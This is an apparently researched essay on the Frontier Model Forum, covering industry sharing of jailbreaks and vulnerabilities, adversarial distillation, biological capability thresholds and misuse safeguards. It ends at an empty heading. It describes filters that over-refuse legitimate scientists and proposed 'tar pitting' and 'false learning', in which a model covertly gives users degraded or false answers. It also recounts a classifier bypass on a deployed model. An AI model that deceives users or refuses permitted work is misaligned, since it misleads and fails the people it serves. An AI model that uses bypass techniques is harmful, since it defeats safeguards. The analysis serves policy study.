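# The Frontier Model Forum and joint industry rules on hazardous AI capabilities

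## The Frontier Model Forum and the idea of private regulation

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association of six American companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models or deploy them at scale: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies use it to work out common practices for a few severe hazards, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024.

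The Forum has no legal power over its members or anyone else. Its work matters to outsiders because of how the members use it. Each member decides which dangerous requests its models will refuse, and hundreds of millions of people use those models. When competitors agree on such rules, they may be serving the public or restricting what it can buy, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

### What the Forum does and who runs it

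The Frontier Model Forum sets out three mandates in *Our mission*: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. Most of its published work is on best practice. By September 2026 its *Publications* list held eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from biosafety thresholds to the security of AI agents. The Forum also makes research grants to advance the science, and the first round was in April 2024. Its executive director put the total for research and evaluations at more than $10 million in written evidence to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum reports in *FMF Information Sharing* that its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March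 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

In US tax law the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for business leagues, chambers of commerce and trade associations. These organisations promote the common interest of a line of business, whereas a charity under section 501(c)(3) must serve a public purpose. Business leagues may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against doing so, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures. The Forum does take part in policy debate, however. In the same testimony Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing information channels "rather than creating entirely new channels", and he asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow firms to share. The Forum has also sent US government bodies five public comments since September 2024. US disclosure law does not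 count committee testimony or comments in a public proceeding as lobbying, so these activities are compatible with the Forum's policy.

The members also share interests beyond safety. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a rival breaches their terms by training its own model on their models' outputs. This work can be justified on safety grounds because, as Meserole pointed out to Congress, the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. It also serves the companies' commercial interests. According to one unnamed source, US officials estimate that the practice costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. Because the work serves both interests, it does not show which the companies would put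 first if the two conflicted.

Member companies fund the Forum through fees and govern it through an operating board made up of their own representatives. Chris Meserole, whose appointment as executive director the founders announced in October 2023, runs it. The founders originally planned to include outsiders. In *Our purpose*, written around the launch, they promised to set up an advisory board with members from diverse backgrounds, and in a 2024 version of *Our mission* the Forum still expected a global advisory board to inform its work. By September 2026, the Forum's description of its governance named only the executive director and the operating board, where members hold every seat. An advisory board may still have met at some point.

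As of September 2024, *Membership* listed three requirements for joining the Forum. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Its safety record must include public acknowledgement that these models pose risks, published guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, review processes that can delay or suspend a release, and support for outside research. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

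In the first test, a general-purpose model counts as "frontier" if it outperforms, on conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capability, all other models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. In autumn 2026, a model qualifies if it outperforms every model that was already in wide use by autumn 2025. A firm can trail the leaders by several months and still pass. The Forum intends this because it wants participants beyond the current leaders. Under the tests, a member must have and publish safety guidelines but can decide what they contain, including any rules about what its models refuse.

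The list has nonetheless stayed short. Meserole named the same six companies in June 2026, and the Forum's list of announcements that September included no membership news after Amazon and Meta joined. No later report of a company joining or leaving has come to light. Three of the six are planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight.

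### What a hazard policy means for a user

A hazard policy is a developer's set of rules on which dangerous requests to refuse, monitor or reserve for vetted users. Most people never read these rules and learn of them only when a model refuses a request.

A biologist who helps choose the strains for next winter's flu vaccine might ask a chatbot to summarise published work on how recent strains have come to evade the antibodies people already carry. The question is routine in her job and the papers are public. It is also a dual-use request, meaning its answer could help with legitimate work or an attack, since someone who wanted a virus to escape immunity might ask the same thing. The developer usually knows little about her beyond what she typed and her account history.

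The policy can affect her request at several points. During training, developers teach a model to decline certain kinds of question, so the model may answer her fully, keep to generalities or refuse. Separate automated filters, usually smaller programs called classifiers, score the request, the draft answer or both for signs of a forbidden subject and block the exchange when the score passes a set level. Setting that level lower stops more attackers but also blocks more biologists. Developers also monitor accounts over time, and a series of questions that are each harmless alone may lead staff to warn the user, restrict her account or close it.

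Under trusted access, the developer checks who a user is and what she does, then gives her capabilities that it withholds from the public. Meserole cited OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, both of which offer advanced cyber capabilities to security specialists so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Refusals and filters depend mainly on the wording of a request, and a biologist and an attacker may type the same words. Checking the user lets the developer treat them differently, but it requires the biologist to prove her identity and leaves the developer to decide whose proof is good enough.

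### Rules for six companies that bind everyone else

Private regulation means rules that non-state bodies make and that in practice bind people outside those bodies. For example, the large payment card networks set a common standard for protecting card data. Shops that want to take cards have to follow it, although no legislature wrote it and most shops had no part in drafting it. Self-regulation is private regulation in which the firms subject to the rules write them.

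The Forum's guidance is self-regulation insofar as it covers how six companies test their models and when they add safeguards. But it also ends up limiting what a biologist can find out through their products, even though she works for none of the companies and did not choose the Forum's board.

That limit reaches the user in stages. The Forum publishes guidance on, for example, the level of biological capability that should cause concern. A member company may use or set aside this guidance in its frontier framework, the published policy that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. The company then builds refusals and filters into its product. The company can depart from the guidance, but the user has no such choice about the filter, because software applies it to each request as it arrives and nobody hears her reasons.

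An act of Congress binds mainly people in the United States, whereas a hazard policy applies wherever the developer sells its service. Other companies that build products on the six firms' models generally inherit their refusals, so a hospital in Brazil may work under rules written in the United States that its software supplier has never read. The Forum has also considered foreign users in its own work, publishing a brief in July 2026 on testing models for weapons and cyber risks in many languages.

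Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran into such rules that same month, when an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into its systems. As Raj reported in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, Hugging Face said that the guardrails on leading American models limited their usefulness for cybersecurity work. It instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. This account comes from Hugging Face and from Nvidia, which had an interest in repeating it because it was launching an alliance for open security tools. Still, it describes a firm outside the Forum whose legitimate defence was hindered by other companies' restrictions, although it had an alternative in GLM 5.2. It does not show that joint work caused those restrictions, since each provider may have adopted similar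 rules on its own.

The case for letting firms write such rules rests largely on their knowledge. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices, that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives do not align with the public interest. It concludes that the law should first require developers to follow high-level principles, that regulators and third parties should closely oversee how they comply, and that the regime should probably become more rule-based over time. On this argument, the six companies' expertise is a good reason to involve them, but not yet a reason for the biologist to accept whatever they agree on.

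### Accepting a rule and having reason to

Legitimacy is the usual name for what is missing at that point, a word with two senses that are easy to confuse. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a rule is legitimate when the people subject to it believe it is rightful. In the normative sense, it is legitimate when they ought to accept it, whatever they believe.

People may accept a rule without good reason, or reject one they have good reason to accept. The biologist may never complain, because she has not heard of the Forum and supposes that the chatbot does not know the answer. Her silence does not show that she accepts the rule or that she has good reason to. Other users may resent a filter that they would endorse if they knew what it had prevented. Surveys and complaint figures therefore bear directly on legitimacy in Weber's sense, but only indirectly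 on whether users have good reason to accept the rule.

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds on which a rule can claim acceptance. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, rests on those affected having had a say in the rule, and output legitimacy, or government for the people, rests on the rule solving the problem it addresses. Scharpf was writing about the European Union. He thought its democratic foundations were weaker than those of its member states, and it had to justify itself largely by dealing with problems that no state could solve alone.

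The Forum depends on output even more heavily. Its board represents six suppliers, and neither the users of their models nor the people an attack would harm elect anyone to it. It can offer competence, because its members know their models from the inside, see attempts at misuse as they happen and can act on the same day. It is hard to show that this works, since success consists largely of attacks that did not take place, which nobody can count with confidence. The burden is spread thinly over people such as the biologist, who may rephrase the question or give up without telling anyone. A hazard policy can stop real attackers and still block so much honest work that its output is poor.

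### Two rival claims about joint rules

One claim is that if the six companies, or a larger group, come to refuse the same requests, their rules gain authority from the number of parties that adopt them. One company's refusal might be a quirk or a marketing decision, but agreement among many developers, and better still among governments, suggests that people with different interests examined the hazard and reached the same view. Wider agreement also means that more of the people affected are represented and that an attacker has fewer unguarded models to try.

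Recent diplomacy relies on this reasoning. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November 2026 six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed a "Paris call" that includes common technical standards. The signatories argued that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and BetaKit questioned how effective the commitments would be without broader support. That doubt also assumes that more signatures would strengthen the commitments.

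The opposing view is that a joint rule on refusals can look much like a cartel to the biologist, whatever its purpose. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell, to whom, or on what terms. If one provider refuses her question, she can try another, and the risk of losing her gives each provider a reason not to make its filters too broad. Once every provider refuses the same question, she has no alternative and they no longer have that incentive. On this view, a company without a public mandate is justified in refusing a customer only because the customer can go elsewhere, so an agreement that all providers will refuse removes the justification for each refusal.

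The disagreement is over what it means for another developer to adopt the rules. If a seventh developer joined the Forum and began refusing the same requests as the other members, people who hold the first claim would see one more party consenting to the rules, while people who hold the second would see one fewer place where the biologist could take her question.

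## How member firms share threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities

Developers learn much of what they know about dangerous uses by monitoring their own models, so one company may find a way around its filters that its rivals have not yet noticed. In 2025 the Forum's members set up a private channel for sharing such findings. Nothing the Forum has published obliges a company that receives a warning to change what its models refuse. A warning can still lead a company to adopt a stricter filter, which then also blocks some requests from honest users.

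### What the 2025 agreement covers

The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, after all its members had signed. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent about a year working out with the firms' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed. It had also tried the idea on material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen, the Forum helped notify researchers doing the same work at other firms.

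Only members may take part. Meserole described the arrangement to Congress as a voluntary "side agreement" to which all six are party. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern:

- A vulnerability is a flaw that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the material a model learns from.
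- A threat is an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A report might name a suspected attacker, describe a method or list technical traces for other firms to look for.
- A capability of concern is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. A company that finds such an ability in a new model can warn competitors whose next models may soon have it too.

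The Forum deliberately kept the channel's scope narrow. It wants to connect the teams that build defences against severe risks, and it argues that they will keep contributing only if what they receive is useful.

The firms sharing these weaknesses compete with each other, so the arrangement required confidentiality and antitrust compliance. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a Frontier Model Forum issue brief from May 2026, says the Forum built "legal and technical architecture" to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum did not describe that architecture, but it did publish the permitted uses of shared material. Recipients may use it to detect threats, make their own models safer during development, prepare for incidents, test models, improve safeguards, do safety research, write internal safety policies,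 monitor for misuse, and find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The Forum expressly limits most of these uses to safety and security, so under those terms a company could not use a rival's report to improve its product in other ways. That limit is hard to enforce. Engineers who learn from a report that a competitor's model can now do something difficult also learn that it is possible, and they can't set that knowledge aside in their ordinary work.

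The permission to use shared material in internal policies matters most to users because it allows one firm's discovery to change another firm's hazard policy. If all six firms react to the same warning in the same way, their refusals will become more alike even without an agreement to align them.

### One safeguard failure, from discovery to a new filter

The Forum has not published an example of information shared through its own channel. The best-documented example of one member finding a fault in another's safeguards involves Amazon and Anthropic, and the public accounts of it do not mention the Forum.

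On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of a model with very strong cyber abilities, protected by classifiers. Amazon researchers soon bypassed the classifiers and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one instance, it also produced code demonstrating a vulnerability. Both companies had signed the 2025 agreement, and the Forum lists this kind of bypass as an example of a vulnerability that members may share.

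According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials with its report on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called over the next several hours. The next day, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. When it declined, they placed Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

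According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and ran the same tests on other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier to recognise the reported behaviour, and by its own measurement the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

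Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and the new classifier widened that margin. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. If she and Anthropic are right, programmers now get more refusals because of a flaw that gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that interpretation, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and had dismissed the report as isolated.

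Amazon may also have used the Forum's channel, but this is not publicly known because Amazon does not discuss its conversations with governments and the firms do not disclose what they share. The channel could not have settled the dispute in either case, because a company that receives a private report decides for itself how serious the problem is, and Anthropic considered this one minor. The government, by contrast, could compel a response within a day.

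Part of the trouble was that the parties had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and late in 2026 the Forum published its own draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, raters score a jailbreak from zero to three on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to deploy and to discover. The added ability counts most and limits the overall rating, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools rates low even if anyone could use it. On Anthropic's account of the tests, Amazon's finding would have scored near the bottom. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then. The scale could help a recipient decide which reports to deal with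 first, but each company would still choose whether to tighten a filter and by how much.

### What the firms say they have exchanged

The Forum first reported results in its *Progress Update* of February 2026. It said that members had shared every kind of material the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance on dual-use requests, but has not published it.

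The Forum did not say in the update how many reports there were, which firms sent them, how long recipients took to act, or whether any filter changed or any attack failed as a result. In May it wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without an example. It also promised further updates over the coming months, but its list of publications in September showed none.

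The Forum's claims about its information-sharing channel are plausible, since anyone who tests filters would want a rival's collection of jailbreaks. But the Forum, which runs the channel, is the only source for these claims, and they would be true even if members had exchanged only a handful of files. Outsiders could judge much better how much protection the channel adds if they knew how long other firms took to fix a vulnerability after one firm discovered it. The change in wrongful refusals after those fixes would indicate the burden on users.

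In the same update, the Forum announced that it would pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. The case for this is strong because an attacker who fails against the six members' models can try a seventh company's, and a developer outside the Forum may see attacks that no member has seen. But wider sharing also makes a leak more likely, and a leaked jailbreak could be used against every model it works on. The Forum has not named any participants, and in May it was still working on the expansion.

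The Forum's mandate includes governments and civil society, but so far the companies share only with each other. The May brief mentions exploring "appropriate" sharing with government partners. It lists civil society among those who take part in information sharing generally, but mentions no plan to bring in civil society groups.

OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding bilateral agreement to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour without keeping the data, according to a report in The Information relayed by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Such a deal would let each company look for faults in the other's models instead of waiting for the other to report them.

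### Evidence of model copying

The members' cooperation against adversarial distillation has attracted more press attention than any of their other information sharing. Developers often train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones, so the dispute is only over outsiders who do this without permission.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information partly to identify and stop those who copy their models. One sign of copying is a very large volume of requests. According to people familiar with the work, the exchange remained limited because the firms were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. When the Hindustan Times reported the work in April 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

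Sharing makes sense here because a copier blocked by one company can turn to another. Later in the year, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers had moved to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. If the report is right, the three companies were still not equally protected, whatever they had shared.

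The safety argument is that a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists coding and scientific reasoning among the abilities that copiers seek. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, warned Congress that such copying helps rival states advance faster and, when a developer releases the copy openly, lets anyone use it without safeguards. The mechanism is credible, but the size of its effect is unknown because the three companies had not shown by April how far Chinese progress depended on distillation. The accusations also come from competitors. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek in a memo to Congress in February and made a similar charge against Moonshot in September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

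The commercial argument against copying applies however safe the copies are. The American companies are counting on paying customers to recover hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and most Chinese developers undercut them by letting users download their models and run them cheaply.

The Forum's definitions blur the two motives. Its brief treats distillation as authorised if it happens within a company or under an open model's permissive licence, and as adversarial mainly when the copier lacks permission. Copying without permission would therefore count as adversarial even if the company added excellent safeguards, while a company that copied an openly licensed model without its safeguards would still be authorised. If safety were the only concern, the distinction would depend on what the copy could do and how well its developer controlled it.

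Cooperation against distillation probably protects both the members' commercial interests and safety. The commercial benefit is more certain, because the safety benefit depends on whether the copies would otherwise have spread without safeguards. This cooperation is also weak evidence of how freely members share jailbreaks. A company that reports a jailbreak helps a rival fix its product and may get nothing back, whereas all three gain when they catch a copier. If the effort succeeds, it will also harm users by weakening some of the open Chinese models that compete with the members' products, the kind that Hugging Face fell back on in July.

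### Sharing, reporting and response

Most of the Forum's May brief distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and is meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting is formal notice to a public authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the work of containing an event and recovering from it, done mostly by the affected company and its contractors.

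The Fable 5 episode had elements of two of these. Anthropic was responding to an incident when it retrained its classifier, and Amazon's call to officials comes closest to a voluntary incident report, although it concerned another company's product. The Forum itself handles only information sharing. It said in slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, two days after the brief, that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

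The distinction affects how lawmakers should write the rules. The Forum argues that if taking part in a sharing group could trigger a duty to report to a regulator, companies would sensibly share less, and others would not hear about near misses. It therefore wants narrow definitions of reportable incidents and voluntary channels for less serious events. Its concern about deterring candour is reasonable, but this arrangement would leave early warnings with six competitors and no public body. The Forum also recommends that those who would have to report incidents, including its own members, help to define them.

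Aviation, which the Forum cites as a model, shares safety information differently. American pilots can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, a public agency that runs the reporting system for the aviation regulator and has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports.

Cybersecurity has long had its own channels, the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged industries to set them up, and banks, hospitals and power companies now use them to exchange warnings about attacks. Like the ISACs, the Forum's channel is voluntary, confidential and specific to one industry, and Meserole presents the two as complementary. Acting on a warning can affect honest customers more in AI, however. When a bank blocks a malicious internet address, its customers rarely notice, but an AI developer that learns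 of a jailbreak may block a whole type of request, which also denies answers to honest customers.

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI, partly to counter distillation. The center would overlap with the Forum's channel, so the Forum has a stake in Meserole's advice against creating new channels.

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had launched the month before, made a broader proposal. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reported that the alliance, by then more than 120 organisations, wanted a confidential exchange for AI security incidents and near misses. The draft includes prompt notice to affected organisations and independent governance, so that no single vendor could control the findings. The Forum's published terms include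 neither. But six firms with an agreement in force can exchange sensitive material sooner and more discreetly than 120 organisations still drafting theirs.

### The unpublished agreement

The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not its text. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members are ever required to share, who decides whether a use is permitted, or what happens to a company that breaks the terms.

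The Forum's reason for secrecy is that much of the material is hazardous. Its February update described resources "too sensitive to release publicly given their associated information hazards". This is a good reason to withhold jailbreaks, because attackers could use a published technique until every affected developer had repaired its filters, and some techniques take a long time to block. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned follows the same reasoning. It gives the lowest discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and the highest to one that is already public.

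However, developers do not apply that reasoning consistently. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* compared two of Anthropic's programmes for outside researchers, a closed one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and a more open one for cyber. It attributed the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 affair, not to the severity of the risks. It also reported that researchers often had to contact staff personally to get a jailbreak to the right team. The members-only agreement does not solve that problem, because an outsider who finds a flaw common to several models has no direct way to submit it to the Forum's channel.

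The safety case for secrecy is also weaker for the contract than for the material shared under it. A clause on who may see a report, or on the penalty for misuse, would not help anyone build a weapon. The firms may have other reasons to keep such clauses private, such as limiting their legal exposure, but the Forum has not publicly given any. The risk of publishing statistics falls between the two. With only six members, a monthly figure might reveal which company had a serious weakness, but yearly totals of reports and repairs, along with average delays, would carry much less risk and would let outsiders begin to judge whether the channel works.

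## How shared practice becomes common biosecurity and cybersecurity rules

The Forum generally produces its biology and cyber papers in the same way. Specialists from the six member firms, usually with outside experts, compare how each firm handles a hazard. The Forum then writes up the points of agreement as a threshold or a list of safeguards, which each member may set aside. The stated aim of the *AI-Bio Workstream* and the *AI-Cyber Workstream* is to develop common approaches to thresholds in their respective fields.

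Much of the influence runs from member firms to the Forum. The Forum based its best-known papers on policies that its members had already published, so the papers are clearer evidence of how firms shaped the common position than of its effect on them.

### A biological threshold taken from six frameworks

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's frontier framework requires extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) is the main comparison of its members' biological thresholds. It found that the six frameworks typically contained slight variations on one idea, which the Forum calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold when it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other help available to them.

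A developer could instead base its threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to what a model can do. It could set an unacceptable probability of disaster, which is what people care about, but nobody can estimate it reliably. It could also describe a scenario, such as a novice making a weapon with the model's help, and test how much the model contributes, although realistic scenarios are hard to write. Most members chose capabilities as a compromise, because developers can test them and they give some indication of the danger.

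Companies that share this idea can still reach different decisions about the same model. As of May 2025, OpenAI measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, and Amazon against whatever research and tools were publicly available. Suppose a new model helps a novice no more than the best free tools of its day, but far more than anything from 2021. It would count as dangerous under OpenAI's wording but might not under Amazon's. The Forum recognized this problem but did not resolve it. A fixed year stops the standard from loosening as public tools improve, but the comparison becomes less realistic over time.

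The firms' thresholds also concerned different people. Anthropic's covered people with a basic scientific or technical background, funding and up to a year of time. Microsoft had a "high" level for help to people of medium skill and a "critical" level for help to people of low skill. Every firm qualified the help with a word such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Frontier Model Forum conceded that each developer has to judge for itself what such words mean.

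The members also did not settle what proves that a model has crossed the threshold. The Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of test, covering the stages where would-be attackers usually get stuck, but it could not say which combination is enough. It also cautions that an attacker needs a laboratory and materials as well as information, so it wants firms to use the threshold mainly to decide when to test further or add safeguards.

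The brief documents the step from six company policies to one common formula, but not any company changing its policy in response. The Forum could have influenced some companies, because it published a brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks the following February. But all six firms had already promised such frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which explains the timing just as well.

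### What the public may learn about biological tests

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), published that March, the Forum took on a different question, namely how much developers should disclose about the tests behind these decisions. It sorted the information into three tiers:

- Developers should publish the research question, the general method, the limitations and the main findings. They should include a sample question from each benchmark, with any hazardous detail removed.
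- They should share detailed methods and full threat models only with trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers.
- They should keep specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets among the few parties who need them.

Ten days later the Forum announced the agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities. The two are compatible only if a competitor whose model may have the same flaw counts as a party who needs to know.

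Access to a test's details can depend on the result. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted companies to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. The public therefore learns least about the models with the tightest restrictions. This secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account would show attackers which abilities to go after, but it also means that people whose requests a company refuses because of a test cannot examine that test.

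In the brief, the Forum justifies confidentiality by citing both safety and the proprietary value of custom benchmarks and training data. Disagreement among the experts also led to less disclosure. Many of them wanted developers to publish how they had boosted a model's performance during testing, which outsiders need to know to interpret the score. The Forum found too little agreement and placed those details in the middle tier. A body that starts from caution and publishes only what its participants agree on will tend to settle disputes about openness in favor of less disclosure.

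Companies' reports differed despite shared guidance, at least at first. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the chemical and biological testing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported for three models released that spring. Each company's report included useful details that the others lacked.

### Safeguards in every framework and safeguards in some

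Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to choose safeguards. The members' frameworks named general techniques without specifying which suited biology. The Frontier Model Forum tried to fill that gap in July 2025 with its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, which grouped the measures into the same five families as its broader report from a month earlier, *Frontier Mitigations*.

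Capability limits aim to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for instance by removing certain documents from its training data. Behavioural training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Detection relies on filters and account monitoring, and access control limits who may use a model, for example through trusted access. The last family supports defences outside the AI industry, such as the screening that some DNA manufacturers do before filling an order.

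The Forum marked each measure in the four families that developers control. One mark is for consensus measures, which the Forum defines as those explicitly mentioned in every member's frontier framework. Another is for measures mentioned in at least one framework but not all, and a third is for measures that are still experimental or only proposed.

| Family | In all six frameworks | In some frameworks | Experimental or proposed |
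|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limits | None | Filtering training data; making a trained model "unlearn" specific knowledge (also marked experimental) | Specialised models with narrower abilities; training on false information |
| Behavioural training | Training on examples of refusals; training on human ratings of answers | Training on feedback from another AI system | Training against attempts to trick the model |
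| Detection | Automated monitoring of inputs and outputs | Custom-trained classifiers; monitoring of accounts for abuse over time | Access that depends on the user's context; slowing or degrading answers covertly |
| Access control | None | Staged release; blocking by location or sanctions list | Identity checks; limits on a model's use of biological tools |

The consensus column contains only two measures. All six firms wrote in their frameworks that they train models to refuse harmful requests and automatically monitor inputs and outputs, but the frameworks otherwise differed. A mark in the column shows only that the frameworks mention a measure, not how strictly firms apply it or how well it works. The Forum declined to recommend an ideal combination because researchers were still learning how safeguards hold up against determined attackers.

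The measures that only some firms mention tend to have obvious drawbacks. Data filtering can remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need along with knowledge that an attacker wants, and a model may still infer the missing parts from harmless material. Staged release starts with a small group of vetted users, but monitoring gets harder as the group grows. Location blocking blocks people who have done nothing wrong and misses anyone who disguises their location. The Forum points out that sanctions lists match real threats imperfectly.

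Two of the experimental measures depend on deceiving the user. In what the Forum calls false learning, developers train a model on invented but plausible accounts of dangerous procedures, so that anyone who follows them fails. In tar pitting, or throttling, a system that detects possible misuse slows its answers or makes them useless or wrong, without telling the user. Deception is attractive because an attacker who is openly refused knows to try another wording, account or provider, which makes the misuse harder to see.

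The Forum acknowledges that false learning and tar pitting could both mislead legitimate researchers. A false answer would be worse for them than a refusal, because after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere. Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, notifies the user when a filter intervenes. The Forum does not report that any member uses either measure. Users would have trouble finding out, since tar pitting works only on people who do not notice it.

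Measures outside the AI industry could spare researchers some of this burden. When DNA manufacturers screen orders, the check applies only to people trying to obtain physical material, so it burdens few of those who merely ask a chatbot about biology. The Forum suggests that AI developers help by sharing what they learn about misuse and by building better screening tools. It noted in 2025 that the law did not require manufacturers to screen orders and that not all of them did.

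### One question under the consensus safeguards

The flu biologist wanted a summary of published work on how recent strains evade antibodies. Suppose her provider has decided that its model crosses the non-expert threshold, which concerns what a novice could do with it. She is an expert with a routine question, but the extra safeguards apply to all users of the product.

Refusal training has shaped the model before she types anything. Developers write sample requests with suitable responses and adjust the model until it imitates them. One sample might be a refusal to help make a virus more dangerous, and another a full explanation of how vaccines work. Her question falls between the two, and the model will tend to treat it like the samples that resemble it most. Developers then have raters compare pairs of answers, and reward the model for the kind the raters prefer. If the raters favour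 general answers over detailed ones whenever viruses come up, the model will learn to stay general.

Next, a monitoring system may search for keywords or use a second language model to classify whether the biologist's question or the draft answer looks dangerous. Her vocabulary overlaps with an attacker's, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that such filters can block many legitimate scientific queries. It also warns that attackers can evade them by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts or spreading it over several accounts. The biologist has no reason to do either, so the filter may stop her more often than it stops a careful attacker.

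She may get a full answer, a vague one or none, and any of these is compatible with the measures marked as consensus. Two firms can both use refusal training and monitor inputs and outputs, yet treat her question in opposite ways, because each chooses its own training samples and filter cut-off. Neither safeguard takes account of who she is. Identity checks and access based on the user's context would, but they were still marked as experimental on the Forum's list in July 2025. The list also included no way for her to contest a block.

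### Two cyber thresholds and the interests of defenders

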